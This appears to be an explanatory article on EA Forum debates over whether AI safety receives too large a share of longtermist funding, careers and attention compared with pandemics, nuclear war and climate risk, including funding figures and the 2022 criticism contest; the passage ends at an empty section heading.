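# Effective Altruism Forum critiques of AI's share of longtermist money, careers and attention

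## Longtermism and how its money, people and attention are divided

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with money and careers. It took shape around 2010, and its early advice was mostly about which global health charities save the most lives per dollar. Many members have since taken up longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Members debate these ideas on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, where readers' up and down votes give each post and comment a score called karma.

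If humanity survives, future people could vastly outnumber those alive now, so an event that ends humanity would also prevent all of those later lives. This is why longtermists care so much about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. (Catastrophic risk is broader and covers very large harm worldwide, whether or not it threatens extinction.) The usual candidates are AI, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. These have little in common scientifically, but EA members treat each as a cause area, a problem that counts as one unit when they allocate money and careers. They compare cause areas much as they once compared charities, by size, by how far extra work would help, and by neglectedness, which is how few resources a problem already receives relative to its size. Donors want to know the marginal value, the good that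 the next dollar or worker would do. Because that dollar can go to only one cause area, the four risks compete for funding.

Forum writers argue over a ranking from Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who helped found the movement. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 6. He estimated the risk from AI at about 1 in 10, from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and from nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each. Ord offered these as order-of-magnitude judgements, any of which could easily be three times too high or too low. Errors of that size could erase or reverse the threefold gap between AI and pandemics, but not the hundredfold gap between AI and nuclear war or climate change.

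Ord later explained part of the nuclear figure in a comment on Benjamin Todd's *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (2024). He had assumed that a nuclear war was roughly ten times as likely to bring down civilisation as to kill everyone outright, but that civilisation would recover nine times in ten. Collapse therefore added about as much existential risk as direct extinction, doubling the total. He did not count how living on the brink of nuclear war might worsen other risks even if no war came. A commenter writing as Arepo thought Ord was too optimistic about recovery, because a second civilisation would have fewer resources and might spend much longer in a dangerous stage of development. Vasco Grilo, by contrast, calculated that Ord's assumptions imply about a 5 in a million chance of extinction from nuclear war each year, some 843,000 times Grilo's own estimate. Given this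 much disagreement, Ord's table is better read as one informed person's ranking than as a measurement.

### What the figures count

Complaints about AI's share tend to conflate three claims: that the share is large, that other causes have shrunk in absolute terms, and that AI caused the shrinkage. The evidence for the first is good, though each figure measures AI's share of a different total.

Todd co-founded the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, which turned its strategy towards AI in 2025. He wrote his post after more than 25 conversations around two conferences in early 2024, mostly with senior managers and researchers. A reader complained that all but three of the bullet points were about AI and asked for news on other fronts. Todd replied that, in his impression, 60% or more of EA resources for catastrophic risk now went to AI safety or to issues downstream of AI. He did not count grants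 or staff. His category was also broad. He said, for example, that even people in biosecurity, the work of preventing and containing pandemics, were "pretty focused" on where AI and biology meet. A count by organisation would put many of those people under biosecurity.

The figures for money are firmer. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published after August 2026, gives yearly totals for both fields. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is much smaller, and the Forum post *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) breaks down its 2025 round. The post assigns each of the 89 recommended organisations to one or two causes, based on the organisation's website, and averages a low and a high estimate for each cause.

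| Source and period | What it counts | AI | Biosecurity | Other catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Todd, May 2024 | EA resources for catastrophic risk (an impression) | 60% or more | no figure | "almost no funding" for nuclear security |
| Coefficient Giving, 2024 | Commitments in the year | $168m | $30m | no figure |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | Commitments in the year | $351m | $65m | no figure |
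| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | AI: expected for the full year; biosecurity: so far | over $1bn | over $150m | no figure |
| *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* | One round of $34.2m | $29.4m (86%) | $2.6m (7%) | $0.16m (0.5%) |

AI received about 85% of Coefficient Giving's combined funding for the two fields in 2024 and 84% in 2025. The true share may be higher, because the funder says its AI totals cover technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, which may exclude policy grants. In 2026, a single $160 million grant for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution was about as large as everything the funder had committed to biosecurity that year.

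AI dominates the longtermist part of the movement's money, but not the whole. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, put Coefficient Giving's total giving for 2025 at over $1 billion, of which AI received roughly a third. The funder's support for global health is growing too. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced that the funder and its main donor would give $4.5 billion over three years to programmes that the charity evaluator GiveWell recommends.

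The number of people working on a cause is harder to measure than its funding. Todd reported a big increase in the number working on AI safety, which he attributed partly to newcomers and partly to existing groups changing subject. He gave the example of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, starting an AI policy think tank. The SFF post also shows some of this shift. Its writer classified organisations only by their last two years of work, because many earlier grantees had since moved mainly or entirely to AI. Funding tables will mostly not show such shifts, because a cause can lose workers without any organisation closing or any grant ending.

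### Whether the other causes have shrunk

The largest funder's biosecurity funding more than doubled in 2025, growing slightly faster than its AI funding, and had more than doubled again before the end of 2026.

A longer series of grant data gives a similar result but leaves more questions open. Jacco Rubens's *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025), a Forum post, compiled grants by year. One reader suspected that nearly all longtermist money had moved to AI, with "breadcrumbs" left for pandemics. Rubens did a quick breakdown of Open Philanthropy's grants and found that, over roughly five years, funding for AI had grown while funding for other longtermist areas had stayed about the same. He concluded that the AI money was either additional or came at the expense of causes outside longtermism.

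Another commenter could not reconcile this with what was happening to several organisations. ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global disaster, had cut back massively. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had both shrunk. The commenter also listed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had closed, though not explicitly for lack of money. Rubens replied that his breakdown covered only Open Philanthropy, not SFF or EA Funds.

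Steady totals at one funder are compatible with cuts at small organisations that depended on another, and the SFF post indicates where some of the money may have gone. Its writer recalled that nuclear risk reduction and preparation for disasters of any kind featured more in earlier rounds, but did not count those years as carefully. In the 2025 round, only about $161,000 went to catastrophic risks other than AI and pandemics. The evidence for shrinkage is therefore fairly strong for a handful of groups that work on nuclear war, food supply or risk in general, though for pandemics it points the other way.

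### Nuclear security after MacArthur

Crowding out means work on one cause shrinks, or fails to grow, because resources went to another. Nuclear security is the natural place to look for it, because the field lost a great deal of money while AI's share was rising.

Most of the loss came from the MacArthur Foundation's decision to stop funding nuclear work. MacArthur, a large American foundation outside the EA movement, had by its own estimate supplied around 45% of philanthropic funding for civil society groups working on nuclear issues. According to its report *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*, it gave the field just over $100 million from 2015 to 2020, decided at the end of 2020 to stop, and set aside a further $30 million for a closing programme. The foundation had built its nuclear work around a "Big Bet" with a deadline. According to the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to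 Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, it wanted to end production of weapons-usable material and eliminate the stockpiles by 2025. Three of its staff, Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, explained in *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* that MacArthur stopped because it "did not see a line of sight" to those goals in time.

AI did not drive MacArthur out of the nuclear field. The staff did not mention AI in their account, and people in the field pointed to other causes: a new president who was reviewing all the foundation's grants, the departure of its lead nuclear officer, and a board more interested in climate and social justice. The timing also fits these causes better, because the decision came years before the steepest growth in AI grants.

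The evidence on whether AI kept others from filling the gap is less favourable to those who put AI first. Some longtermist money did arrive. In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, Toma (2022) estimated the remaining gap at about $5 million a year after 2023, after allowing for new funders such as Longview, a grantmaker close to EA. MacArthur had been giving around $17 million a year, so the new funders apparently promised to cover much of it. But Toma also thought that merely replacing MacArthur's funding would leave the field highly neglected. In February 2024, grantees told Inside Philanthropy, for *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*, that nuclear work faced the most acute trouble of the programmes the foundation was closing. Three months later, Todd guessed that philanthropic funding for nuclear security totalled perhaps $30 million. By comparison, Coefficient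 Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for one AI safety laboratory, Redwood Research.

Arepo asked Todd why Open Philanthropy did not do more, when it could double the field's funding with barely any effect on its own budget. Todd was not sure this was a mistake, and leaned towards thinking AI safety and the worst biological risks more pressing. He added that the funder had limited staff, who could use their time to make larger grants elsewhere instead of small grants in a new area. Coefficient Giving still names staff time as the main limit on its work. This is crowding out in the weaker sense that a field fails to grow, and it results more from a shortage of grantmakers' time than of money. However, this explanation rests on Todd's interpretation of another organisation's reasons, and work on pandemics also takes up grantmakers' time.

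### How few people decide

What one funder chooses to skip matters so much because there are so few funders. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried had become one of EA's biggest backers, collapsed in November 2022. After that, Todd wrote, funding became "even more dramatically concentrated" under Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Berger counted just over $200 million from all other donors in 2025, which means the couple provided roughly four-fifths of the total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round had a single funder, the investor Jaan Tallinn, and twelve people who recommended grants to him, according to its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). Coefficient Giving has also reduced the number of people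 who approve its grants in order to move faster, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator.

Todd suggested that $1 billion in an independent foundation could be worth several times the same sum added to Open Philanthropy. Robi Rahman, a commenter, asked how that could be true unless Open Philanthropy was choosing its grants very badly. Todd replied with a rough calculation. If the community has $20 billion to allocate, and a second group of grantmakers improved future decisions by 10%, that alone would be worth $2 billion. Since $1 billion was about 5% of Open Philanthropy's capital, the new foundation could double the value of its money by finding just one overlooked grant for every twenty that Open Philanthropy made, as long as each was twice as good as Open Philanthropy's marginal grant. Another commenter, Jason, doubted that anyone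 could do this consistently and cheaply, and pointed out that the new foundation would end up funding things Open Philanthropy would have funded anyway, which Todd conceded.

The 10% is an assumption and could just as well be 2%, but the argument applies to the smaller causes even without an exact number. A group working on nuclear winter needs one sympathetic funder, and when there are only two or three to ask, a single refusal may leave it unfunded.

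### The Anthropic money

New donors are now arriving from the AI industry. In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman's *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) drew attention to the many employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, who had an "EA-ish outlook" and might soon have billions to give. Kaufman, who works in biosecurity, concluded that other donors should give sooner, before that money made theirs less useful. A week later *The funding conversation we left unfinished* (2025), by a Forum writer called jenn, discussed the effect on the movement itself. jenn recalled that EA had just begun to argue in 2022 about what sudden wealth was doing to it when FTX collapsed and the argument stopped. jenn worried that the attraction of status and showy spending had never gone away and would return stronger. A commenter added the problem of conflicts of interest when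 the money comes from AI insiders. In later comments jenn expected a double-digit percentage of the new money to go to the broader EA community instead of directly to GiveWell.

Kaufman had used a valuation of $300 billion and a prediction market's median date of June 2027 for a stock market listing. Anthropic listed on November 19, 2026 at $1.5 trillion. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Pollard (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. That is around a hundred times what Coefficient Giving directed in 2025. The company also matches employees' gifts of shares, but many of its 5,300 staff cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

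Nobody yet knows how much of the money Anthropic employees plan to give away will go to AI safety. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* predicts that EA will have an outsized influence, and notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and co-founder Jack Clark have publicly pledged at least 10% of their income to effective charities. But that influence could equally direct money to malaria nets or farm animals. Pollard found antipoverty and animal welfare groups preparing for growth, and one Anthropic co-founder is about to donate to a US government savings programme for children, which is unrelated to existential risk. Coefficient Giving is already spending faster on AI, pandemics, global health and farm animals, partly so that organisations in each field will be ready for the new donors.

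New donors will not necessarily be financially independent of the existing ones. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz were heavily invested in AI, as Anthropic's staff plainly are. He asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted got an estimate of 10% from Claude and would have guessed higher. Such a crash would hit old and new funders together, and the biosecurity and nuclear groups that rely on them would lose funding along with the AI groups.

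## The case that AI takes too large a share

Most critics of AI's share of longtermist money and careers accept that AI could be an existential risk, but they doubt that anyone knows enough to rank it so far above pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Some think that treating this ranking as settled is itself harmful.

### Risks that are hard to rule out

Longtermists tend to worry most about the risks that are hardest to study. In Ord's table, for example, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from "unforeseen" human activity, which by definition nobody has examined, at 1 in 30, the same as for engineered pandemics and far higher than for nuclear war. Garfinkel (2022), in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, explained how a reasonable person could rank risks this way even if the obscure ones were no worse than the familiar ones.

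Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, imagined someone hearing about a risk that sounds as if it could end humanity. At first, it may be reasonable for them to have about 10% credence (degree of belief) that the risk will lead to existential catastrophe by default. If they could then learn much more about it, there would be roughly a 90% chance that they would end up less worried. In the simplest case, full information would move their credence to 0 nine times in ten and to 1 the remaining time. Those outcomes average 10%, so it is not a mistake to start there.

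However, the credence falls only for risks that people can study. In the comments, Garfinkel listed six plausible candidates: nuclear war, misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from what people intended), pandemics, nanotechnology, climate change and overpopulation. Suppose researchers could fully investigate five of these, and the five are independent. The chance that all five would prove minor is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%. If they did, the sixth would top the list with its original 10%, even though nobody had learned anything about it.

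Garfinkel thought something like this had happened with climate change and AI. Climate researchers have models with a decent record, evidence of how past temperature changes affected living things, and well-defined quantities such as sea level. People who study misaligned AI had to rely on abstract arguments about "intelligence" and "objectives", loose analogies, and the behaviour of AI systems that would probably differ greatly from later ones. They also had one historical case, the evolution of human intelligence, which differs from AI in important ways. Garfinkel could not see how anyone would become confident that the risk was tiny, even if it was.

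But he did not conclude that longtermists should work less on AI. He compared the situation to two slot machines, each with a 90% chance of never paying and a 10% chance of always paying. The player cannot see the winnings. The first machine has a model number, so the player can ring the manufacturer, who will probably say that it never pays. The second has no markings. The player should then keep pulling the second lever, because a 10% chance of a payout is better than almost none. Similarly, someone can expect to look too worried about AI in hindsight and still be right to focus on it now. The argument therefore gives little support for moving money today. It does weaken the case for treating AI's high rank as a finding about AI, since part of that rank may come from how little has been found out about it.

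One commenter thought 10% was far too high a starting credence. Many things provoke a first reaction of "maybe that could be a huge threat", and the commenter expected to dismiss about 99% of them later. If credence in the dismissed risks falls to 1% and credence in the rest rises to 100%, the starting credence should be at most 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1, or about 2%. In reply to a different reader, Garfinkel explained that he meant 10% only for the most plausible handful of risks, and that starting below 1% was reasonable for something like the collapse of honeybee populations. The first commenter had accepted that 10% could be justified if people who had thought hard about a risk were still worried about it. The two positions therefore differ mostly over which risks belong in the handful. The starting credence matters a great deal when later evidence is too weak to change it.

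A commenter replied that AI is less obscure than Garfinkel made it sound. The commenter argued that a technology's projected power is itself evidence, and that if people may build systems more powerful than humans within a century, starting from a 50% risk "might not be unreasonable". Garfinkel had said that his argument would not persuade people who already found the case for AI risk close to decisive.

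*Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* (Trötzmüller, 2022) reports interviews with 22 EA members who either did not think AI could plausibly cause human extinction or thought the movement overrated the problem. Much of the discussion was about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, was possible or dangerous, but several interviewees also compared AI with other risks. One did not expect AGI within 50 years, saw nuclear weapons and bioweapons as nearer dangers, and wanted more spent on those. Another thought some other catastrophe might destroy technological civilisation before anyone could build AGI. Others said that money was limited, that attention to AI should not mean ignoring other threats, and that the movement was pushing people into AI who would do better in other fields.

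These interviews are useful as a collection of reasons, but they do not show how common each reason is, because Trötzmüller advertised for people who thought the concern overblown and did not count how often each argument came up. About 60% of the interviewees had spent 50 hours or less on the subject, and one reader suggested that people with more exposure would have given better arguments. Trötzmüller found only a few of the arguments convincing and did not meaningfully change his own view.

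The argument for putting nuclear war and bioweapons first because AGI is far off has also become less convincing. When Trötzmüller asked what would follow if AGI were 20 years away, one sceptical interviewee said that a lot of effort would be justified even if it was unlikely to succeed. By 2025 many people expected AGI sooner than that. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, wrote that AI had advanced much faster than most people anticipated, and took seriously the prospect of better-than-human AI within ten years.

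### Staffing compared with risk

A Forum commenter who worked in biosecurity compared the number of people working on AI and on biosecurity with estimates of the two risks. According to figures from one of Todd's conference talks, 18% of engaged EA members worked on AI alignment and 4% on biosecurity, a ratio of 4.5 to 1, while Ord estimated that AI was only three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics. The commenter acknowledged that the comparison left out a lot, but was moderately confident that more people should move into biosecurity, particularly while governments seemed open to preparing for pandemics.

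Even taken at face value, the comparison supports only a modest change. The two fields together had 22% of engaged members, so a 3 to 1 split would put 16.5% in AI and 5.5% in biosecurity. Only 1.5% of engaged members would have to move, although biosecurity's workforce would grow by more than a third.

The ratio also doesn't show by itself where the next person should work. Matching staff to risk is the right rule if increasing either field's workforce by, say, a tenth would remove the same fraction of that field's risk. The value of one more worker is then proportional to the risk divided by the number of people already working on it, which is 10/18, or 0.56, for AI and 3.3/4, or 0.83, for biosecurity. On that assumption, the next person would do about one and a half times as much good in biosecurity, as the commenter's comparison implies.

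Small changes to the inputs remove this advantage:

- **People outside EA.** The percentages cover only engaged EA members, but the value of another worker depends on everyone in the field. Pandemic preparedness had its own specialists long before EA existed, while AI safety grew up largely inside the movement. If outsiders added the equivalent of just two more percentage points to biosecurity and nothing to AI, the two figures would be equal.
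- **How much work helps.** The advantage also disappears if the same proportional increase in staff removes one and a half times as large a fraction of the risk from AI as of the risk from pandemics. A difference the other way would strengthen the case for biosecurity.
- **The risk estimates.** If Ord's two figures were off in opposite directions by the factor of three he allowed for, the true ratio of AI risk to pandemic risk could be anywhere from 27 to 1 down to 1 to 3.

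To settle the question, someone would need to estimate how much one more person would reduce existential risk in each field, given the jobs and mentors available now. They would also need to know what that person would otherwise have done and whether an equally good candidate would have filled the post anyway. These figures would differ from person to person, so a virologist deciding whether to retrain in machine learning would learn very little from a movement-wide average.

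In 2025 MacAskill judged, without giving numbers, that people who entered neglected areas such as AI-enabled coups or the welfare of AI systems would generally do more good than additional technical safety researchers. His reason was that fellowships and high salaries were already drawing people into technical work. His main caution was that few organisations in the neglected areas could employ anyone yet. His judgement supports the critics' view that becoming another AI safety researcher may no longer be the most useful thing a recruit can do. But most of the areas he wanted to add also concern AI, so adding them would do little for work on pandemics or nuclear war.

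### Looking for one thing that kills everyone

Both the ratio and Garfinkel's argument treat each risk as separate, with its own probability. Cremer and Kemp objected to this approach in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They were criticising their own field, as researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

Cremer and Kemp argued that researchers using the field's most influential approach assess each hazard by whether it could cause extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. This requires them to imagine what Cremer and Kemp call a kill mechanism, a series of events that kills every human. The requirement favours AI because there is so little evidence to limit what researchers can imagine. A researcher looking for a route from global warming to extinction has to account for a great deal of climate data, and may well conclude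 that there is no such route. Nobody can test a story about a machine that does not exist yet, so nobody can rule it out. Cremer and Kemp warned that a field searching for a single hazard that could kill everyone "will end up writing science fiction". They pointed out that Ord himself had called the case for AI risk the most speculative of any major risk in his book. They also objected that writers treat AI as a single hazard, when it covers many scenarios that depend on different assumptions.

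Ord allows for indirect effects by calling something a "risk factor" if it makes an existential catastrophe more likely without causing one directly, and he thinks such factors deserve some resources. Cremer and Kemp replied that nobody understands societies well enough to separate risk factors from direct risks. They preferred the approach of climate and disaster researchers, who study the hazard itself and people's exposure, vulnerability and response to it. Researchers using this approach would ask how much climate change, for example, raises the overall chance of extinction in a world with particular weaknesses. They would also consider how the loss of trade, food and government after a nuclear war could leave people who survived the explosions and the cold vulnerable to later threats.

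Cremer and Kemp argued that the ranking of risks such as AI and climate change depends too much on researchers' imaginations to be a basis for allocating money. They did not claim that climate change is more dangerous than AI. By their count, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for AI and $99 million for biosecurity by December 2021, a ratio of about two to one. In 2025, the funder committed more than five times as much to AI as to biosecurity.

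Futerman (2022) developed the idea in *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, a talk at an EA conference in Rotterdam. He explained the terms with a peanut allergy, in which the peanut is the hazard, the allergy is the vulnerability, and being in the same room as the peanut is the exposure. He then described a deadly pandemic that spreads through international trade. Governments cut transport in response, and the cuts combine with climate change to cause famines that end in collapse. It would be odd to blame the collapse on any one of these causes, and a researcher who studied each separately might judge them all survivable.

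Futerman also accused EA members of a double standard. Many of them fear an intelligence explosion, in which AI passes some threshold, improves itself rapidly and then does something dangerous that nobody can predict. They accept this without a detailed account of how people would die. But when someone suggests that climate change could pass thresholds and set off failures in food, water and finance, they ask for the exact steps. In Cremer and Kemp's slightly different account, AI benefits because people can tell a more complete story about it. In both accounts, AI faces a lower burden of proof than climate change.

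Replying in the comments on *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, Ord agreed that the field needs both approaches, but said he starts with the simplest model and adds complexity only to fix a glaring fault. He said simple models produce insights that other people can check, and he was happy to wait for those who favour complex ones to show important results. Haydn Belfield offered an example from research on how island nations would cope with disasters, which found that New Zealand grows plenty of food but moves it by road, and has closed its only oil refinery. Studying hazards one at a time would probably have missed this.

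John Halstead, who had written a long report arguing that climate change adds little to existential risk, thought Futerman's reasoning led to implausible conclusions. If climate change can bring down civilisation through knock-on effects, he argued, so could badly priced water, antibiotic resistance or the war on drugs, which do comparable economic damage. Adding up all these risks would make doom almost certain. The reasoning also made it hard to explain why the poorer and more fragile world of the 1920s survived its own weather disasters. Futerman replied that such problems may well contribute to the overall risk, and that economic models work badly in the extreme conditions that matter here.

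Halstead also asked why AI and widely available bioweapons would not set off knock-on effects as well. This is the harder objection when deciding how to divide money, because a method that raises every estimate may leave the order unchanged. Futerman had another reason for caution from his own research on how a nuclear war would affect the climate of a world already deliberately reflecting sunlight. It was very unclear that the reflection made the effects worse, and he thought it probably made them slightly milder. Interactions between risks therefore need studying case by case. The argument about method is more convincing as a case for funding general resilience, such as food supplies that survive a breakdown in trade, than as a case for moving climate change up the list. Such resilience work received almost nothing in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round.

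### Narrower careers and discussion

The remaining complaint is about how the movement treats people who might choose another cause. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, which predates his Forum post, Garfinkel worried that EA sometimes gives the impression that AI matters most "by such a large margin" that people doing other good work should switch. He wanted much better analysis of the arguments before he would feel comfortable recommending that.

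In 2023 a former president of Columbia University's EA group described on the Forum how this impression could affect students. At the end of one introductory course, the president asked five participants which problem was most pressing. Two chose AI safety, although neither had any background in AI. The president encouraged them to apply for conferences and advanced programmes without asking how they had reached that view, and did not follow up with the other three. Almost every highly engaged member the president knew had settled on AI, apart from some who had arrived already committed to animals or trained in biology. The president also suspected that courses mainly attract people already inclined towards these views, which would make the organisers less responsible for this pattern.

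William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded EA, replied in a comment that he feared AI safety would end up "eating EA". He wanted significantly more resources for AI safety, but he worried about losing a community that could still ask what does the most good if AI progress slowed, if AI stopped being neglected, or if the case for AI safety turned out to be wrong. He added that leading researchers were often less certain than the general mood suggested.

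Another commenter thought that the takeover had largely happened, and objected to three posts in which prominent members advised dropping talk of EA or longtermism and simply telling people that AI was likely to kill them. The commenter thought this pitch distracted people from comparable risks of dying in a nuclear war, a great power war, a supervolcanic eruption or an ordinary pandemic. The objection is a good one. Longtermists rank AI far above nuclear war mainly because they think AI is more likely to end humanity altogether, and the pitch leaves that reason out. For someone who only wants to avoid being killed, a war that spares a tenth of humanity is nearly as bad as one that spares nobody, so the gap between AI and nuclear war should shrink. The commenter also recalled hearing that only about 10% of Open Philanthropy's funding went to causes outside longtermism, but accepted the correction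 when others pointed out that most of it did.

Some commenters defended student groups' emphasis on existential risk in recruitment. They argued that global health charities can turn money directly into bed nets, whereas work on existential risk needs committed people who can work out what to do. A student group might therefore sensibly recruit for existential risk even if its organisers thought global health equally important. This is a fair explanation of why student groups favour longtermist causes, but it doesn't explain why so many recruits choose AI over biosecurity or nuclear policy, since it applies equally to all three.

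Two years later, MacAskill reported that AI safety groups were often displacing EA groups on university campuses. *The Soul of EA is in Trouble*, a Forum essay of May 2025, described a similar change among professionals, many of whom had once called themselves effective altruists but now said only that they worked on AI safety. The essay opened with a retreat of about 25 people at which nearly every session was about AI, with "some lip service to biosecurity". The writer admitted fictionalising the retreat, so its details are illustrative rather than data. The writer also criticised 80,000 Hours for turning its strategy towards AI, since comparing causes had been the core of its work.

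The writer's main fear is that people will lose sight of why they chose AI. An organisation might play down existential risk to win allies and hire talented staff, planning to return to it later, and then find that its new staff never cared about it. The writer had met graduates of a course run by BlueDot, an AI safety training organisation, who seemed unaware that existential risk was a concern. If that is common, some of the people and money counted under AI safety may be doing little for the long-term future, and the totals would then overstate AI's share of useful work.

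One defence of the change is that EA programmes had always judged themselves mainly by how many people they moved into AI, and were now being honest about it. The writer replied that the programmes should have been aiming for whatever did the most good, which for some people would have been another cause. The writer does not claim that matters have reached a crisis, and accepts that many individual decisions to drop the EA label were sensible. One reader thought the essay understated the problem. The reader argued that people who expect AGI very soon feel they have no time to check their assumptions, so they rely on experts' quick judgements, and the movement no longer has the debates it would need to notice a mistake.

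## The 2022 criticism contest and what it rewarded

On 1 June, Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022) announced the EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest on the Forum, offering prize money for work that questioned EA's ideas, organisations or practices. Red teaming means deliberately looking for the weak points of a view or plan. The judges gave prizes to 31 entries, one of which was private. None of the 30 public winners argued mainly that AI was crowding out work on other risks.

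### Rules and judging

The prize money came from FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, through a programme that let other people choose some of its grants. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the Forum, helped organise the contest. Entrants had until 1 September to post their work on the Forum with the contest's tag or submit it through a form. They could enter anonymously and did not need any connection to EA. The organisers accepted only work dated 25 March 2022 or later, which ruled out Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk*, published the year before.

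Judges had to ask how far an entry had changed their minds about something important. They also looked for entries that recommended a specific change, focused on a few claims, addressed existing replies and preferably said something new, though no entry needed to do all of these. At least two judges would read each entry, no judge could veto a winner, and judges would step aside if they had a conflict of interest. Vaintrob and colleagues said they might also award $100,000 for work likely to cause "a very significant course adjustment" in EA, but nobody won that prize.

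The contest drew 341 submissions, 105 of them through the form. The organisers disqualified about 45, mostly for being too old. The panel cast nearly 800 votes, or little more than two per entry, and about 60 entries became finalists. On 1 October the organisers announced $120,000 in prizes:

- **$25,000** went to Alex Bates for two posts on how GiveWell models cost-effectiveness.
- **$20,000 each** went to Jennifer Lin, for a review of a report on AI timelines (forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive), and Lukas Gloor, for a framework for population ethics, the part of ethics concerned with creating new people.
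- **$5,000 each** went to seven runners-up.
- **$1,000 each** went to twenty honourable mentions, some of which only two judges had scored.

### Where the prize money went

The organisers said they had not chosen winners by category, but they grouped the winners by subject afterwards. The table mostly follows those groups and counts Bates's two posts separately.

| Subject | Winning entries | Prize money |
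|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 9 | $32,000 |
| GiveWell and cost-effectiveness models | 4 | $27,000 |
| AI | 2 | $25,000 |
| Other EA organisations and funders | 5 | $17,000 |
| EA's culture and general outlook | 9 | $17,000 |
| Climate change and energy | 2 | $2,000 |

About a fifth of the prize money went to entries about AI, all of which criticised how EA members think about it. No public winner was mainly a case for giving pandemics or nuclear war more resources. The private entry, by Nuño Sempere, criticised an organisation that the judges did not name, so it could conceivably have been about AI's share. The judges accepted that keeping the entry private would do more good, but encouraged Sempere to publish it if the organisation had not dealt with the entry's core claims within a year.

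### The winners that came closest

Lin reviewed Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which many longtermists used to judge how soon transformative AI might arrive. Cotra estimated how much computation such an AI would need by comparing it with biological processes, including all the computation that evolution performed in producing human brains. The evolution estimate is treated as a rough upper limit because developers who could repeat a search of that size should be able to find a design that works. Lin replied that a search succeeds only if the space being searched contains a good design and the search can find it efficiently. Nobody knew how to specify such a space. Lin also saw reasons to doubt that the AI designs of 2022 would scale up to AGI, though later progress has weakened that doubt.

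The judges thought that these criticisms addressed the core of the report. They were less happy that Lin gave little help to people who had to make decisions before anyone could answer the criticisms. That gap also matters to donors deciding how to divide their money. If AGI might be much further off than Cotra's report suggested, they have less reason to rush money into AI and more reason to deal with existing dangers, such as nuclear weapons. But showing that a forecast is poorly supported does not show that AGI will arrive later than forecast.

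Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* took a runner-up prize. It used the nuclear-age stories of the physicist Leo Szilárd and the war planner Daniel Ellsberg to show how clever, well-meaning people can talk themselves into an arms race. Belfield feared that people working on AGI would do the same. The judges liked the example but found the advice to EA vague. Belfield was warning about how people might work on AI, so a reader could accept the whole argument and still want AI to have a larger share of longtermist resources.

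The two climate and energy entries came closer to a complaint about priorities. In *The most important climate change uncertainty*, cwa objected to EA's focus on warming above 6°C, arguing that medium warming was much more likely and that most of the uncertainty came from poor models of its effects. The judges were less sure than usual whether this was right. John Halstead, who also argued against Futerman on cascading risks, replied that research in climate economics suggests limits to the harm from medium warming, which other commenters disputed. If cwa was right, climate change's low place in Ord's ranking rests partly on unreliable models of damage. That would be a reason to study the damage more, but it would not show that the ranking was wrong.

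Corentin Biteau argued in *The great energy descent* that EA might have missed a coming decline in the energy available to society. The judges called the idea "really-big-if-true" and thought it could affect many of EA's priorities, but found the entry weak on how the world might adapt. Biteau replied in the comments that societies would try to adapt, but might have little time if oil production had already peaked. This complaint, too, was that EA had overlooked a problem, and it did not depend on money having gone to AI.

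Abraham Rowe's *Critiques of EA that I want to read* dealt more directly with the movement's habits. It listed criticisms that Rowe hoped other people would develop, including one about social pressure on members who are not longtermists. The post has 460 karma, one of the highest scores among the posts tagged under the EA Forum's *Criticism and Red Teaming Contest* (2022). The judges said it raised serious issues and prompted discussion, but that its points were vague and it did not say which mattered most. Pressure on non-longtermists also differs slightly from pressure to choose AI, since someone working on pandemics may be just as much a longtermist.

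Michael Plant won $1,000 for examining how Open Philanthropy chose between causes. The judges praised him for bringing out hidden assumptions and suggesting alternatives, but complained that he defined "worldview", a central term, in a way the funder had rejected.

### Entries that won nothing

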